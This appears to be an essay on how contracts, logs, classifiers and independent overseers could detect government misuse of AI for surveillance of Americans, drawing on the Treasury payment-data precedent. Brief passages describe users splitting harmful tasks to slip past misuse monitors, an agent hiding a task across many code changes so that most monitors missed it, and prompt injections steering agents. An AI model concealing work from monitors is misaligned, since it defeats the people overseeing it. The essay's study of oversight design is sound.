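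These figures all assume that a reviewer can recognize a violation by reading it. That is reasonable if the contract bans every search for Americans. But if it bans only intentional ones, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 searches are violations and the other 800 are mistakes or by-products. The classifier would flag about 180 of the intentional searches and 720 of the others, and the text of both kinds might look the same.

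### Records that bear on purpose

In the passage that thezvi quotes, Brad Carson's hostile government lawyer also imagines an official asking who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on March 2. The query would be the same whether the official was looking for a foreign agent who carries a Samsung or for people who attended a protest there.

Later queries reveal more about what the official intended. Suppose he then asks where those phones spend the night, matches the addresses to names, and requests one woman's movements for the next three weeks. Carson's lawyer would have trouble arguing that this is not tracking. The sequence of queries can also clear an official. If he drops each phone as soon as the model reports that its owner is probably American, the log supports his claim that he was looking for foreigners.

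The data an official loads can be equally good evidence of intent. An analyst looking for a foreign courier has a use for phone records from an airport, but he would have a harder time explaining why he added a state's voter file. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, so a match in that file is also good evidence that he knew he was looking at Americans. He might say he loaded the file to exclude them, and auditors could check his next query to see whether he did.

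A stated purpose is most useful if the official has to enter it before the search runs. As the Epsilon case showed, people who expect an investigation can write innocent explanations in advance. But an auditor can compare the explanation with the rest of the log. "Identify foreign courier network" fits badly with a search that used a voter file and three weeks of one woman's movements. A false statement of purpose is some evidence that the official knew the real purpose was forbidden.

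Of the actions a log records, changes to filters are the closest to evidence of a user's state of mind. If an official believes his target is probably American and switches off the citizenship check before searching, the log records the deliberate avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires for willful blindness. Officials may also switch off the check for an innocent reason, such as that it wrongly excludes foreigners with American phone numbers. The system should therefore record who changed the filter, what reason they gave and which searches ran before anyone restored it.

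Continuing after a warning can show knowledge, depending on how accurate and specific the warning is. If fewer than 2 percent of warnings are right, as in the example above, officials will learn to click through them, and a click will prove little. A message that 30,000 of the phones in a data set spend the night at American homes is much harder to dismiss. An official who reads it and continues at least knows whose records he is searching.

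Even a complete log doesn't record what users say to each other outside the system. Two officials can agree over lunch to find out who a senator has been meeting, then run the searches under a genuine counterintelligence assignment. Logs are therefore better evidence of what users knew than of what they intended, so even a vendor with good access to them would gain more from a ban on knowing surveillance than from a ban on intentional surveillance.

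### When an agent does the searching

AI agents weaken the evidence an auditor can get from a sequence of prompts, because the official may write only one instruction. Suppose he tells an agent to find everyone in Chicago who may be helping a foreign courier. The agent turns addresses into map coordinates, lists the phones near them, matches those phones to property records and ranks the names. It may hand each job to a separate copy of the model. An auditor who sampled one of these steps at random would see clerical work, so auditors need to sample whole assignments.

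Users can also split a task to get it past a filter. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, including many in which a user breaks a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and tested 17 monitoring setups. The better setups, which judged what the agent did as well as what people wrote to it, were good at separating harmful transcripts from innocent ones. But every setup was poor at finding the point where a split task turned harmful.

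In a contract dispute, the moment when Americans' records came in can matter as much as the overall verdict. Under a ban on knowing surveillance, the agency answers only for what it did after someone knew those records were involved. A monitor that flags an assignment as suspicious without locating that moment gives the vendor only part of the evidence it needs. A monitor that judges each step separately would do worse. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which an agent spread a hidden task over many changes to a program's code. Showing monitors more of the history did not help, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the task.

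It is also unclear whose intent counts. OpenAI's clause provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance, but it does not name a user. The candidates include the official who wrote the instruction, the engineer who gave the agent access to the phone records and the supervisor who accepted the list of names. Each can truthfully say that he did not decide to search 30,000 Americans' records. In some cases, nobody at the agency intended any surveillance. The benchmark includes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material that an agent reads. If a prompt injection caused an agent to surveil Americans, only the person who planted the injection would have intended the surveillance.

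A contract can treat each step an agent takes as the act of the person who assigned the task, much as employers answer for what employees do at work. That settles who searched but not what he knew. The agent may have written in its working notes that most of the phones belong to Americans, and no person may have read them. The definition of knowledge suggested in the previous section refers to "anyone" who requests, runs or supervises a search, which a court would probably limit to people. A drafter could add a sentence:

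> The Department knows any fact that the system records in its notes or results, starting one day after the system records it.

The agency could fairly object that AI agents can produce thousands of pages a day and that some of what they write is wrong. A narrower rule could cover only facts in a summary at the top of the system's results. Officials would then have to read one page, and a vendor would not have to prove that they had read it.

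### Who could read a classified log

| Design | Who reads the queries | Can the reader question the official? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared vendor staff | Employees the agency admits | Informally | They may be unable to tell their company what they saw |
| Inspector general | Government investigators | Yes | The vendor cannot make them open a case |
| Log kept by the agency | The agency | Yes | No outside reader |
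| Sealed log | A reviewer, after a dispute begins | Only if the contract allows it | It misses searches that bypass the log |
| Independent overseers | Cleared outsiders, as searches run | Yes | The agency has to agree to let them in |

Cleared vendor staff understand the model best, but they may be too involved in the work to audit it impartially. OpenAI's engineers can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, according to The Intercept. An engineer who helped an analyst set up a search would be auditing his own work. An inspector general is more independent, and a contract could let the vendor refer suspicious patterns to that office, though the contract could not guarantee an inquiry.

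Some writers would give the vendor no role. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should control the logs, the limits on use and the final decision, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. They worry that a military cannot otherwise reconstruct why a vendor's system refused a request in a crisis. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but the worry is reasonable. Their proposed log would record prompts, model versions, the rules each request triggered and every human intervention, which is nearly everything an auditor would want. The state could keep that log and still give an outsider the right to read it. Without that right, the state would be the only judge of whether it had kept its promise to the vendor.

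Sealing the log would make later changes detectable. The system could compute a short code, called a hash, from each day's entries and the previous day's hash, and send only the hash to the vendor. The vendor could not recover the queries from it. If someone later deleted or rewrote an entry, the log would no longer match the vendor's hashes. That would have helped 4DD, the software company whose evidence officials destroyed. It would not catch searches that never reached the log, like those that FBI employees ran through an uncounted filtering tool.

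### Monitoring without reading

A vendor could also learn something about use without seeing any queries. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders special access to AI, lists signals such as the volume, frequency and timing of requests. It also suggests homomorphic encryption, which would let a monitor analyze usage patterns without decrypting the data. With these methods, the vendor could get a monthly report of how many searches covered more than 1,000 Americans, how often officials switched off a filter, and how often they continued after a warning.

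Such counts would help a vendor decide what to ask about, but they could not show the purpose of the use. A jump in location searches might come from a new surveillance program or a hostage rescue. The methods are also immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes privacy as a key challenge in tracking how people use AI. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate users. An agency would object more strongly to monitoring, because even the timing of its searches could reveal an operation.

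*Asymmetry by Design* notes that AI developers also have a commercial incentive to monitor less than their rivals, since customers may prefer more privacy. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, so a vendor that insists on audits would be competing against a more accommodating one.

### The overseers inside the Treasury

In one case, a private supplier's representatives check a US agency's secret searches. After the September 11 attacks, the U.S. Treasury began ordering a company that carries payment messages between banks to hand over records for use against terrorism. Since 2010, an agreement with the European Union has governed the data stored in Europe. Treasury analysts must enter information on a search's link to terrorism before running it. Overseers appointed by the company and by the European Commission can watch searches as they happen,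 demand more justification and block them.

Between December 2018 and November 2021, the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, most of them as they ran and the rest within one working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. The European Commission judged this oversight effective in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). Searches require existing evidence that gives "a reason to believe" the subject is connected to terrorism. An overseer can test that against the analyst's written justification without deciding what the analyst intended.

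The European reviewers also checked 20 searches and found no violations. Even if 3 percent of all searches broke the rules, a sample of 20 would more likely than not contain no violations, so most of the assurance comes from the overseers. But their oversight has limits. In an earlier period, the European overseer had to wait for a security clearance and could check some searches only afterward. In 2017 Treasury staff left a copy of old data on a piece of hardware, and nobody noticed for about 17 months, until the Treasury found and reported it. The overseers' control over searches also does not settle how long the Treasury keeps the records its analysts extract, and the European Commission asked for written procedures on this.

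The overseers had about 828 searches a month to check. An office using AI agents could produce that many queries in a few minutes, so a similar team would have to rely on a classifier. If the team read 828 of the flagged queries in the earlier example each month, it would find about 15 violations. If the contract defined a violation by what the search did, those 15 would be enough to show the agency and the vendor that something was wrong. Under a ban on intentional surveillance, the overseers would also have to question 15 officials about their motives and decide whom to believe.

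Europe had unusual leverage in negotiating these terms. Until the end of 2009, the company stored all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. In January 2010 it split its system into separate European and American zones, which put some messages out of reach of the Treasury's usual orders. The European Parliament then rejected the first version of the agreement. An AI vendor that demands overseers has no such leverage over the Pentagon, which can buy a model from a competitor. If antitrust law allowed it, several vendors could ask for the same overseers together, perhaps in the Pentagon's planned working group. Congress could also require overseers for every vendor's model.
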